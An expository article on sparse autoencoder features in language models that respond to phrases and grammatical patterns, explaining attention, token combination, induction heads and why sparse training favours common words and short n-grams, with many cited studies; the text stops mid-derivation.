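# Sparse autoencoder features that respond to phrases and grammatical patterns

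## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what it means for one to respond to a phrase

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features (or "latents" in some papers), and researchers usually label a feature with the text on which it is active, such as "Leeds" or characters in Arabic script.

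Such a label is incomplete for many features, because they are active on a word only when certain other words come before it. For example, a feature might be active on "to" in "I need to leave" but not in "I went to Leeds". It might be responding to the exact pair "need to", or to any verb that takes an infinitive, or it might represent a grammatical fact that the model uses to choose its next word. Each possibility can lead to a very different conclusion about what the feature's activation means.

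### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A token usually includes the space before the word, so " Ralph" mid-sentence can be one token, while "Ralph" after an opening quotation mark splits into "R" and "alph". The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

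Every layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer has two parts. The feed-forward network (or MLP) works on each position separately. The attention heads copy information from one position to another, and they are the only parts that do so. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one attention head adds the following to the residual stream at position $i$:

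$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from it, and the weights $a_{i,j}$, which are positive and sum to one, determine how much comes from each position. The condition $j \le i$, which matters most for phrase features, means that a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Models of this type learn by predicting each token from the tokens before it, and the task would be trivial if a position could receive information from the token being predicted.

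The vector at "to" in "I need to leave" depends only on "I", "need" and "to", so it is more than a vector for the word "to". Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because they believe the stream often reserves some of its dimensions for information about tokens other than the current one.

### How the autoencoder rewrites a vector

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the vector space, so that the directions overlap. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

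It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $a$,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat a = W_{dec}\, f + b_{dec}$$

The vector $f$ has one entry per feature, and $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then reconstructs the input as $\hat a$. Feature $i$ contributes $f_i d_i$ to this reconstruction, where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ and gives the feature's direction. The encoder weights therefore determine when a feature is active, and the decoder weights determine which direction it represents in the model's vector space. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as the pair of its encoder and decoder weights.

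The dictionary is normally much larger than the vector. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4. With so many entries available there are endless ways to rebuild a vector, and training needs a rule that favours short sums. The original rule adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

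$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also pushes every positive activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a Top-K rule, under which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Under this rule, whether a feature is active at a given token depends partly on how strongly other features activate there, so a feature can be set to zero even when the words that normally activate it are present.

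This training uses only vectors, with no reference to words. Bricken and colleagues took vectors from 250 tokens in each text and shuffled them with vectors from other texts before giving them to the SAE. An SAE of this standard design processes one vector at a time, without access to neighbouring positions. If a feature is sensitive to an earlier word, the language model must already have put information about that word into the vector.

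As an example with invented numbers, suppose that multiplying one row of the encoder with the vector gives 3.0 at "to" in "I need to leave" and 0.9 at "to" in "I went to Leeds", and that the bias for this feature is −1.2. The activations are then 1.8 and 0. The token and its position are the same in both sentences, so the whole difference comes from what attention, and the layers working on its output, added to the vector.

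### How researchers read a feature

A trained SAE does not label its features, so to find out what a feature responds to, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record the activation $f_i(x,t)$ of feature $i$ at each token position $t$ of each text $x$, and look at the passages where that activation is highest. Fernandez-Boullon and Magarinos-Docampo (2026) observe in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* that existing analyses describe features almost exclusively by lists of top-activating tokens or by their decoder weights.

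A label can seem more accurate than it is when judged only by the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script and found that 98% of the tokens on which it was strongly active were Arabic, compared with 25% of those on which it was barely active. For this reason, their human grader scored examples from eleven evenly spaced bands of activation instead of only the highest. Their display highlights the token in each example and shows four tokens on either side, which tends to draw the reader's attention to the highlighted token.

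### Firing position and trigger

The highlighted token is the firing position: the place at which the SAE's activation was high. The trigger is the word or set of words whose presence made it high. The two can coincide, but backward-only attention guarantees only this much:

$$f_i(x,t) = F_i(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t)$$

The activation at position $t$ is a function of the token there and all the tokens before it. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, so in their set-up there are at most 63 earlier tokens. For a single-token feature, $F_i$ depends only on $x_t$, while for a sequence-sensitive feature it also depends on which tokens come earlier and in what order.

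Suppose a feature fires on "to". If it responds to the token alone, it should activate equally in "need to leave" and "went to Leeds", but if it responds to "to" after a verb of necessity, it should activate only in "need to leave". If every top example contains "need to", both explanations fit, and someone has to test the feature on "went to", which keeps the token "to" but changes the word before it.

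Changing the word after a token doesn't affect a feature's activation at that token, because the activation depends only on the text up to and including it. This limits what grammatical labels can describe. "I went to Leeds" contains a preposition and "I went to see her" contains an infinitive of purpose, but the two sentences are identical through "to", so every feature has the same activation on that word in both. The difference can first appear at "Leeds" or "see". A feature that appears to mark infinitives on the word "to" must be relying on earlier words that make an infinitive likely.

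The words to the right of a highlight still show what usually comes next. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of nouns such as "denominator". Their DNA feature fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the string of bases begins, because that prefix normally introduces one. Someone reading the whole example would probably think the feature was responding to the bases, which had not yet appeared when it fired.

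Features that track a broad topic can also fire on punctuation and words with little content. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE that learns a separate timescale for each feature. The fast features were active more often at nouns, while the slow ones were active more often at punctuation and conjunctions. Automated explanations of the slow features pointed to broad topics. This SAE differs from the standard design, so the pattern may not hold in others. Where it does, labeling such a feature "comma" would accurately describe where it fires but miss the topic it tracks.

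### Grades of explanation

Between "fires on this word" and "represents a grammatical fact" lie several intermediate claims. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Explanation | Invented example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Fires on every "to" | The token at the firing position settles the activation |
| Set of tokens | Fires on "must", "should" and "ought" | The token belongs to the set; context is irrelevant |
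| N-gram | Fires on "to" directly after "need" | An exact run of tokens ends at the firing position |
| Skipgram | Fires on "and" in "to [any word] and" | Fixed tokens surround an open slot |
| Grammatical construction | Fires on "to" after "need", "hopes", "unable" and other words that call for an infinitive | The grammar matches, including in wordings that are rare |
| Style or discourse pattern | Fires throughout step-by-step cooking instructions | A longer stretch of text has a certain manner or organisation |
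| Variable the model computes and uses | Is active while the subject is plural; without it the model writes "is" where "are" belongs | The feature tracks the property, and later layers depend on it |

A skipgram that triggers a feature consists entirely of tokens already in the text. This differs from the "skip-trigrams" of Elhage and colleagues, which have the form "A… BC", as in "keep… in mind", and end with the token the model predicts.

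Several explanations can fit the same examples, so choosing between them requires texts where they predict different activations. An n-gram explanation predicts that a "need to" feature will also fire in "they matched each patient's need to a bed", where "need" is a noun and "to" a preposition. A grammatical explanation predicts that it will not fire there but will fire in "she hopes to leave". Showing that the model uses the feature requires other evidence, because a feature can recognise plural subjects without error even if later layers don't use it. Researchers test this by ablation (subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the vector and seeing how the model's predictions change) or by steering (adding the feature's direction and observing the output).

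Published scales are usually coarser. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the grader looks at ten strong activations of a feature and chooses between no reusable rule, a surface rule, and a coherent semantic or functional concept. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases and local syntax, so a feature that fires on "to" gets the same grade as one that fires on "to" before an infinitive. That suits a study looking for semantic features, but it doesn't distinguish most of the differences that matter for phrases.

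Even the lowest grade, a feature that responds to a single token, is hard to define. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply three conditions to a feature's twenty top-activating tokens. The gap between the highest and second-highest activations must be at least 30% of the highest, a single token (counting its variants) must fill at least 60% of the twenty places, and that token must be a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 of 294,912 features passed. Of these, 91% were in the first layer, which Cho and colleagues connect with attention not yet having moved information between positions. Without the complete-word condition, 4,227 features pass, so the count depends as much on the definition as on the model.

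The definition also has a gap, because the 60% condition depends only on the token where the feature fires. A feature for "to" after "need" would fill all twenty places with "to". Bricken and colleagues' rule has the same problem, since it labels a feature "single token" if the most active token is the same in all twenty of its top examples. Both rules find features dominated by one word, but neither tests whether that word alone is enough to activate them. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), which starts from the input tokens instead, reports that 24% of the features it tested did not activate on any single token.

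### Token-in-context features in 2023

*Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the papers that established SAEs as a method for language models, already described features of this kind. It covered "token-in-context" features, such as one for "the" in mathematics and one for "<" in HTML. The number of these features surprised Bricken and colleagues. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. They also found a feature that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", and a chain of features that together reproduce a stock phrase from software licences.

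The features found depended on the size of the dictionary. In small dictionaries, some features fired on every instance of a token, such as "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature split into many features, each with its own contexts and its own effect on the predicted next token. A feature that seems to respond to a single token may therefore combine several features that respond to different sequences.

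As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of the model with its weights randomly shuffled. This SAE still produced many single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. This is decent evidence that the context-dependent features reflect something the model learned, since the statistics of the text alone did not produce them. The evidence comes from the MLP activations of a one-layer model, rather than from the residual stream.

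Bricken and colleagues were less sure why a model would have a separate feature for "the" in physics, when it could combine one feature for "the" with another for physics. The L1 penalty might be responsible, because it is smaller when one feature is active than when two are. They thought the model itself was probably part of the reason too. Two separate features would add their effects on the next token, making both words that follow "the" and words common in physics more likely. A dedicated feature can favour the particular nouns that follow "the" in a physics text, which gives a sharper prediction.

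## How information about earlier words reaches a single position

A feature can respond to a phrase such as "need to" only if an attention head first moves information about "need" to the position of "to". Something then has to respond to the two words together but not to either one alone.

### Copying the previous token

Some attention heads, called previous-token heads, put almost all of their weight on the position just before the current one, whatever the words are. At "to" in "I need to leave", the weight $a_{i,i-1}$ is close to 1, so the head adds roughly $x_{i-1}W_{OV}$ to the residual stream, where $x_{i-1}$ is the vector at "need".

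The matrix $W_{OV}$ changes the direction of what it copies, so "need" has one direction at its own position and another in the copy at the next position. The vector at "to" in "need to" can therefore contain "this token is 'to'" and "the previous token was 'need'" as separate directions. Without this change, "need to" and "to need" would produce the same vector at their last word, since both would be the sum of the same two parts.

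### A toy neuron for "need to"

An MLP neuron can combine the two directions by adding them and applying a threshold. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, which is positive only when $x$ and $y$ are both 1.

Here is a version with invented numbers. Let $c$ be the strength of "this token is 'to'" and $p$ the strength of "the previous token was 'need'":

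$$n = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.0\,c + 1.0\,p - 1.5)$$

| Text up to the current token | $c$ | $p$ | Total with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| need to | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| went to | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| need a | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| to need | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| needs to | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the vectors for "needs" and "need" are similar, as the last row supposes, the neuron also fires on "needs to". It would fire on "hopes to" as well if the vector for "hopes" were similar enough. Someone reading its examples might infer a grammatical rule about verbs that take an infinitive, but the neuron has only a threshold and a measure of similarity. It can also miss "need to" itself. If the head puts only 0.4 of its weight on "need", the total is −0.1, which is too low for the neuron to fire.

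When the neuron fires, it adds its output direction to the residual stream, and later layers can use that direction just as they use the direction for a word. A head in the next layer could copy the direction for "need to" to the position of "leave", where another neuron could combine it with the direction for "leave". The model can represent longer phrases this way by combining two parts at a time.

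### The same threshold inside the SAE

An SAE's encoder row has the same form as this neuron, with a set of weights, a bias and a ReLU. Suppose the vector at "to" contains both directions but no neuron has combined them. An encoder row with a weight of 1.0 on each direction and a total bias of −1.5 still gives a feature that fires on "need to" and on neither word alone. The SAE has then computed a conjunction that the language model itself may never have computed.

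Bricken and colleagues saw the similarity between SAEs and MLP layers as an advantage. They worried that more powerful methods might recover features the model can't access, whereas an SAE should be about as powerful as an MLP layer. This makes it plausible that an MLP layer could compute the features an SAE finds, but it doesn't show that one does. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar concern about linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. If a model represents "red" and "triangle" separately, a probe that adds the two can appear to find a "red triangle" feature.

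Comparing the vectors for four word pairs at the same layer would help to separate the two cases:

$$\Delta = v(\text{need to}) - v(\text{went to}) - v(\text{need a}) + v(\text{went a})$$

If each vector is just the sum of a part for the current token and a part for the previous one, the parts cancel and $\Delta$ is zero. If the toy neuron has fired, only the first vector contains its output, so $\Delta$ is 0.5 times the neuron's output direction. Real vectors won't cancel exactly, because other neurons also respond to these words and the model rescales its vectors between layers. If the product of the feature's encoder row with $\Delta$ is close to zero, the threshold that makes the feature specific to "need to" is mostly in the SAE.

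### Early evidence from neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found individual neurons that act as detectors of roughly this kind. They recorded MLP neurons over more than 5 million tokens in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time that certain tokens appeared, and if those few tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. Unlike the single-token rules for SAE features described earlier, this rule tests whether the token alone is enough to activate the neuron. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, more than the smaller models. Larger models also had more neurons specialised for bigrams and trigrams, and here the gap between large and small models was even wider.

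However, a phrase doesn't need its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to distinguish each compound from word pairs that shared only one of its words. Many individual neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated n-grams. One neuron that fired on "prime factors" also fired on "Coven" after "International".

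The researchers then added up the activations of three neurons that responded to "social security". Each neuron had other triggers, but the sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. The phrase is therefore represented in superposition, as a direction across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue that n-grams suit superposition because only one n-gram of a given length can end at any position, so the model never has to represent two of them there at once. They also found that early layers tend to combine large input weights with large negative biases, as expected under a threshold scheme. This evidence is indirect because it comes from statistics over whole layers rather than tests of particular phrases.

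### How models assemble words from several tokens

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, so a model has to combine tokens even to represent a single word. Researchers have traced this process more closely for words than for phrases. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) compared real words with nonwords in Llama2-7B. They made the nonwords by recombining tokens from real words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier using the vector at the last token distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy. At the second-to-last token of longer words, accuracy was only 61%, which suggests that the model detects the word once it is complete.

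They also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that resembled the vector for the whole word. They could recover the whole word from the vector at "ing" in 85% of cases before the removal and 18% after it. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) separates the role of attention from that of the MLP. The researchers split single-token words in two and measured how close the vector at the second piece came to the model's vector for the intact word. In Llama2-7B, "po" + "or" came close to "poor", but "err" + "or" did not come close to "error". The second piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from the first. The researchers then copied the attention output at "or" from the successful word, "poor", into the failed one, "error". Across 6,409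 such pairs, doing this in the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap to the successful word.

They also used pairs that shared the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". For these pairs, inserting the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while inserting the MLP output from the same layer closed 53%. This is strong evidence that attention brings information about the earlier token to the current position, where the MLP combines it with the current token. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the MLP had these same roles in all twelve models they tested.

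Longer words took more layers: 80% of the gap closed by Layer 2 (counting from zero) for two-token words and by Layer 6 for six-token words. Each middle token relayed information forward in a window of two or three layers, and the window was one layer deeper at each successive position. The number of layers also depended on the type of position encoding. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention heads direct access to relative distance, needed one to five layers, while models with learned absolute positions, as in GPT-2, needed five to ten.

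It is unclear how far these results apply to phrases made of ordinary words. When Busigin and Pinter ran the attention experiment on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. "Need to" may behave more like "the cat" than like a split word. Scaling the MLP's output up from zero improved the result smoothly, which Busigin and Pinter take as evidence against a discrete lookup. However, they scaled the output after each neuron had applied its nonlinearity, so individual neurons could still have thresholds like the one in the toy case.

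After a model combines tokens into a word, the individual tokens can become harder to recover. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to use the vector at one position to identify the token there and up to three tokens before it. At the last token of names and multi-token words, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for both the current token and the preceding ones. Accuracy did not fall this way at other tokens.

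The researchers used this drop to search for sequences that a model treats as units, and in Llama-3-8b they found "thank you for your understanding". The search was unreliable and missed nearly all of the known multi-token words and names, but this example suggests that some fixed expressions may go through the same process as split words. If so, an SAE on a later layer could have a feature that responds to the whole expression at a position where the model has lost much of the information about its individual words.

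### SAEs on attention outputs

The residual stream mixes what attention brought from earlier words with everything else at a position. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the combined outputs of the attention heads in a layer instead. These outputs are weighted sums over the current and earlier positions, so it is possible to divide a feature's activation among the tokens that contributed to it. Before the biases and the ReLU, the activation of feature $i$ at position $t$ is

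$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le t} a^{h}_{t,j}\,\big(w_{i,h} \cdot v^{h}_{j}\big)$$

Here $v^h_j$ is the vector that head $h$ takes from position $j$, and $w_{i,h}$ is the part of the feature's encoder row that applies to that head. Each term is one position's contribution through one head. For a "need to" feature, the term for "need" should be large.

The method treats the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to a position. The word at the position with the largest contribution may not be the one that matters, because the vector there can already contain information about earlier words.

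Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most associated with each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly had features for single tokens and bigrams, while those in layers 4 to 9 had more features for grammatical and semantic patterns, including phrases used in reasoning and justification. They assigned these categories by hand, so the boundaries are rough. Still, the trend fits the idea that later layers build on simpler combinations.

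A feature's response to a word can depend on where that word appeared earlier in the text. In one experiment, GPT-2 small should predict "Mary" after "John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to". Three features in layer 5 affected this prediction, and they fired on the repeated name depending on whether it had first appeared before or after "and".

To test this interpretation, the researchers replaced the attention outputs at the repeated name with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences had different names and extra text but kept the same order around "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the correct name, relative to removing the outputs. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

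### N-grams, skipgrams and repetition

To recognize a fixed n-gram, a model must attend to earlier words by their distance. In "in order to", one attention head at "to" could attend one position back and another two positions back, or the model could first combine "in order" and then copy the result to the position of "to". Either way, the model can distinguish word order because it represents a word differently depending on how far back it was.

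For a skipgram with exactly one open position, such as "to [any word] and", a head that attends two positions back also works. When the gap varies in length, as in "either … or", a head has to find "either" by its content rather than its distance. The order of the two words still matters, since a head at "or" can only attend to an "either" that came before it.

Attention can lose the order of the earlier words. A head that puts half its weight on "salt" and half on "butter" would produce the same output at "and" in "salt, butter and" as in "butter, salt and", because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The outputs are identical only if the vectors at "salt" and "butter" contain no information about position or about each other. After the first layers, they usually do contain such information, so a feature in a later layer may depend on order even if a similar one in an early layer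 doesn't. Shuffling the earlier words is a way to test whether a feature depends on their order.

Repetition needs a different mechanism, because the words to be repeated aren't fixed in advance. If "blackboard" appears early in a text and "black" appears again later, the model can predict "board" in two steps. First, a previous-token head adds the information that the previous token was "black" to the vector at "board". In a later layer, a head at the second "black" attends to the position with that information and copies "board" from it. Researchers call this process induction, and they call the heads that do the copying induction heads.

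Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each correspond to predicting a particular token by induction, including one for "board" in a two-layer model. This feature fires when a token that came right before "board" earlier in the text appears for the second time, so it could fire on "black" in one text and "key" in another. No list of phrases can capture this trigger, because it is a relationship between two parts of the text. In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature was inactive. "Board" was an unlikely continuation in all of them, often because a stronger repetition made another token more likely.

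Induction heads also differ in how much of the earlier sequence has to match. In GPT-2 small, head 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token to copy when only one preceding token matched. Head 5.1 put less than 0.3 there, but more than 0.7 when two or more tokens matched in order. When researchers took natural text with a longer match and replaced one of the matching tokens so that only the last still matched, head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. A feature that relies on head 5.1 would therefore be much more sensitive to the exact sequence than one that relies on head 5.5.

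Matching tokens don't fully determine which earlier occurrence of a token a head uses. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compares copying heads with a rule that picks the occurrence preceded by the longest run of matching tokens. In about a tenth of cases, the heads differed from the rule and were right. The occurrence they used in those cases usually had no matching token before it.

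Some heads copy meaning rather than exact tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified "concept induction heads", which attend to the end of a multi-token word and help copy the whole word. In Llama-2-7b, disabling these heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Disabling the token-level induction heads instead left the model unable to copy nonsense sequences, and with 32 of those heads disabled it paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Where the separation holds, rewording a phrase could stop a feature that depends on token-level heads from firing without stopping one that depends on concept induction heads.

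## Why sparse training favours common words and short phrases

The vector at one position can contain information about many earlier words, but an SAE can't have a feature for every combination of them. Its dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and only a few can be active at once. Researchers have used each of these limits to explain why so many features respond to common words and short phrases. With a fixed number of entries, training lowers the error most by using them for whatever occurs most often. A property that needs only one feature also takes up fewer of the few active features than a property that needs many.

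### The frequency explanation

Training minimises the average loss over vectors, so frequent patterns have more influence on the result. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm counted n-grams in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and found that many were over a million times more common than an arbitrary n-gram.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a formal version of the argument. Suppose that property $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of vectors. When it is present, the loss is 1 if the dictionary has no entry for it and $\lambda$ (the sparsity cost) if it has one. Adding an entry then lowers the average loss by

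$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

The best use of $N$ entries is therefore to cover the $N$ most frequent properties. In an invented example where "to" makes up 2% of tokens and "need to" ends at 0.01% of positions, an entry for "to" saves 200 times as much as one for "need to". A larger dictionary can include both. The argument is based on treating properties as unrelated, although every "need to" contains a "to".

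The frequency argument so far is incomplete, because common n-grams can dominate training only if the last few tokens determine most of each vector. Vectors depend on a short n-gram alone only at the first few positions of a text. Most training vectors come from later positions, where the preceding text is almost always unique.

Dooms and Wilhelm took the vector at the last token of about 38,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long, and compared it with the vectors the model produces for single tokens without context. In every model and layer they tested, the closest single-token vector belonged to the prompt's own last token, or to a variant with different capitals or spacing, more than 20% of the time. The models had vocabularies of about 52,000 to 256,000 tokens, so a match would almost never happen by chance. In a comment on their post about *Tokenized SAEs*, they report exact matches for 35%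 to 77% of prompts in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, with the lowest figure in layer 10. In this model, the last three tokens together generally approximated the full prompt's vector well.

This supports the frequency explanation, because an SAE can remove much of its error by reconstructing the last few tokens. The rest of the vector still matters, though. Dooms and Wilhelm note that replacing the full vector with its n-gram approximation would make the model's predictions worse. The part that depends on distant context can be small and still have a large effect on the next word.

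The reconstruction errors also fit the explanation. In layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 small, the SAE reconstructed common single tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer features. Among the 92,000 most common bigrams, more frequent ones such as "of the" and "in the" also had lower errors, but the trend was weaker. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest this is because common bigrams consist of common tokens, which the SAE already reconstructs well. However, the language model also saw common tokens more often during its own training, which might itself make their vectors easier to reconstruct.

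### How many features respond to common n-grams

Dooms and Wilhelm studied RES-JB, a public set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer. They estimate that 35–45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. They don't detail how they made these estimates, but they describe a related test at layer 8. They ran the model on each token in its vocabulary, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and recorded which features were active. They found that 76% of the features were active on at least one token. The other 24%, mentioned earlier, were active on none.

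They then checked whether these results predicted the tokens on which a feature fires in ordinary text. Among the 76%, the token with the strongest activation was a correct prediction for 39% of features, and at least one of the activating tokens was correct for 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary, one below and one above the 35–45% estimate.

The estimates for single tokens and bigrams add up to more than 100% because the two groups overlap. For example, a feature that fires on every "the" also fires on "of the". If every single-token feature is also in the bigram group, then 25–35% of features respond to a common bigram but not to a common token alone. A feature for "need to" would be one of these.

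Dooms and Wilhelm also tried the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. A minority of layer-8 features responded to none of them, and the two researchers found these features' behaviour more interesting semantically. In their post, they give 24% as the share of features that respond to no short n-gram. But in a footnote there, as in the paper, they report that single tokens activate 76% of features, so 24% is more likely to be the share that no single token activates. The share that responds to no n-gram should be smaller, since some features that need more than one token will respond to a longer n-gram.

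Whether a feature is active or inactive in the test doesn't establish what it responds to. A feature might be inactive because it depends on position, since every token in the test came right after the opening marker. A feature might also be weakly active on "to" alone but much more active on "need to". The 76% therefore includes features for which context matters a great deal.

Using a stricter definition, Cho and colleagues found only one single-token feature at layer 8 in the same dictionaries. They require a gap between a feature's two highest activations, which excludes a feature that fires about equally on two occurrences of "told". When Dooms and Wilhelm labelled the first 21 features at layer 8 by hand, they described 13 as responding to a token or a set of tokens. Three more responded to sets of bigrams, such as "s" after a number in "20s". The sample is small, but it suggests that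 the stricter definition excludes most features that a reader would describe with a single word.

### The effect of dictionary size

Dooms and Wilhelm found few features in small dictionaries that corresponded to one token or a small set of tokens. Features in medium-sized dictionaries each responded to several tokens, and those in the largest dictionaries were specific to fewer tokens. The "P" feature that Bricken and colleagues studied also split into more specific features in larger dictionaries.

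The share of features that represent tokens can fall even while those features become more specific. About 25% of features had directions similar to those of single tokens in a dictionary with 64 times as many entries as the vector has numbers, while the share was as high as 66% in smaller dictionaries. We would expect a fall like this from the frequency argument, because once the common tokens have their own features, further entries go to rarer patterns. The comparison is imperfect, since the larger dictionary also had more features that were almost never active.

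Cho and colleagues found the opposite trend with their strict definition, as the share of single-token features nearly doubled when the dictionary grew eightfold. Both results can be true if larger dictionaries replace features for several related words with features for one word each, since only the one-word features pass the strict test.

Larger dictionaries might not always reach rarer patterns. Michaud and colleagues consider properties that vary continuously, such as position on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by dividing the circle among more and more features, each active on a smaller arc. In a simulation with one very common property like this, a dictionary of 100 million entries covered only 3 million properties. If the contexts of "the" vary continuously, this could help explain why Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features for it. But Michaud and colleagues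 leave open whether this happens in real models. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the space early.

### Where frequency falls short

Frequency alone doesn't predict which words get a single-token feature. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found that only 5.7% of single-token features were for the thousand most common tokens, compared with 20.4% of other features. Two-thirds were for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. They suggest that words in this range are common enough to need their own features, while the model can represent very common function words through their contexts. If so, "to" would be less likely than "triangle" to have a single-token feature and more likely to have several features for different contexts.

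Another way to test the frequency explanation is to remove what the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way, so the features stayed specific to one or a few tokens.

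Like Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights, this shows that an SAE can find single-token features even in a model that has learned nothing. The researchers also gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so "to" no longer had a consistent representation. Activations then spread over many tokens at every layer, which suggests that single-token features require little more than a consistent vector for each token. Consistent vectors explain phrase features less well, because the wider spread in later layers appeared only in trained models. However, a wide spread over tokens is only an indirect sign of phrase sensitivity, since a feature for "need to" fires on just one token.

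### The sparsity explanation

The second explanation would apply even if every pattern were equally common. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, consider texts in which a language model reasons step by step. These texts often share certain words, such as "wait", but differ in phrasing and in how they divide the problem into steps. The researchers model an activation vector from such a text as

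$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the shared wording, which the paper calls the cue, and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies between the texts. It varies equally in each of $k-1$ other directions, and its average squared length is 1. The varying part, $bg$, therefore has an average squared length, or energy, of $b^2$, however many directions it covers.

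They give the SAE an ideal dictionary, with one entry for each of the $k$ directions, all perpendicular to each other. The activations $z$ are the ones that minimise

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the dictionary directions. Because these are perpendicular, each activation can be calculated separately. For the cue, the task is to minimise $(z-a)^2 + \lambda|z|$, and the solution is

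$$z_1 = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

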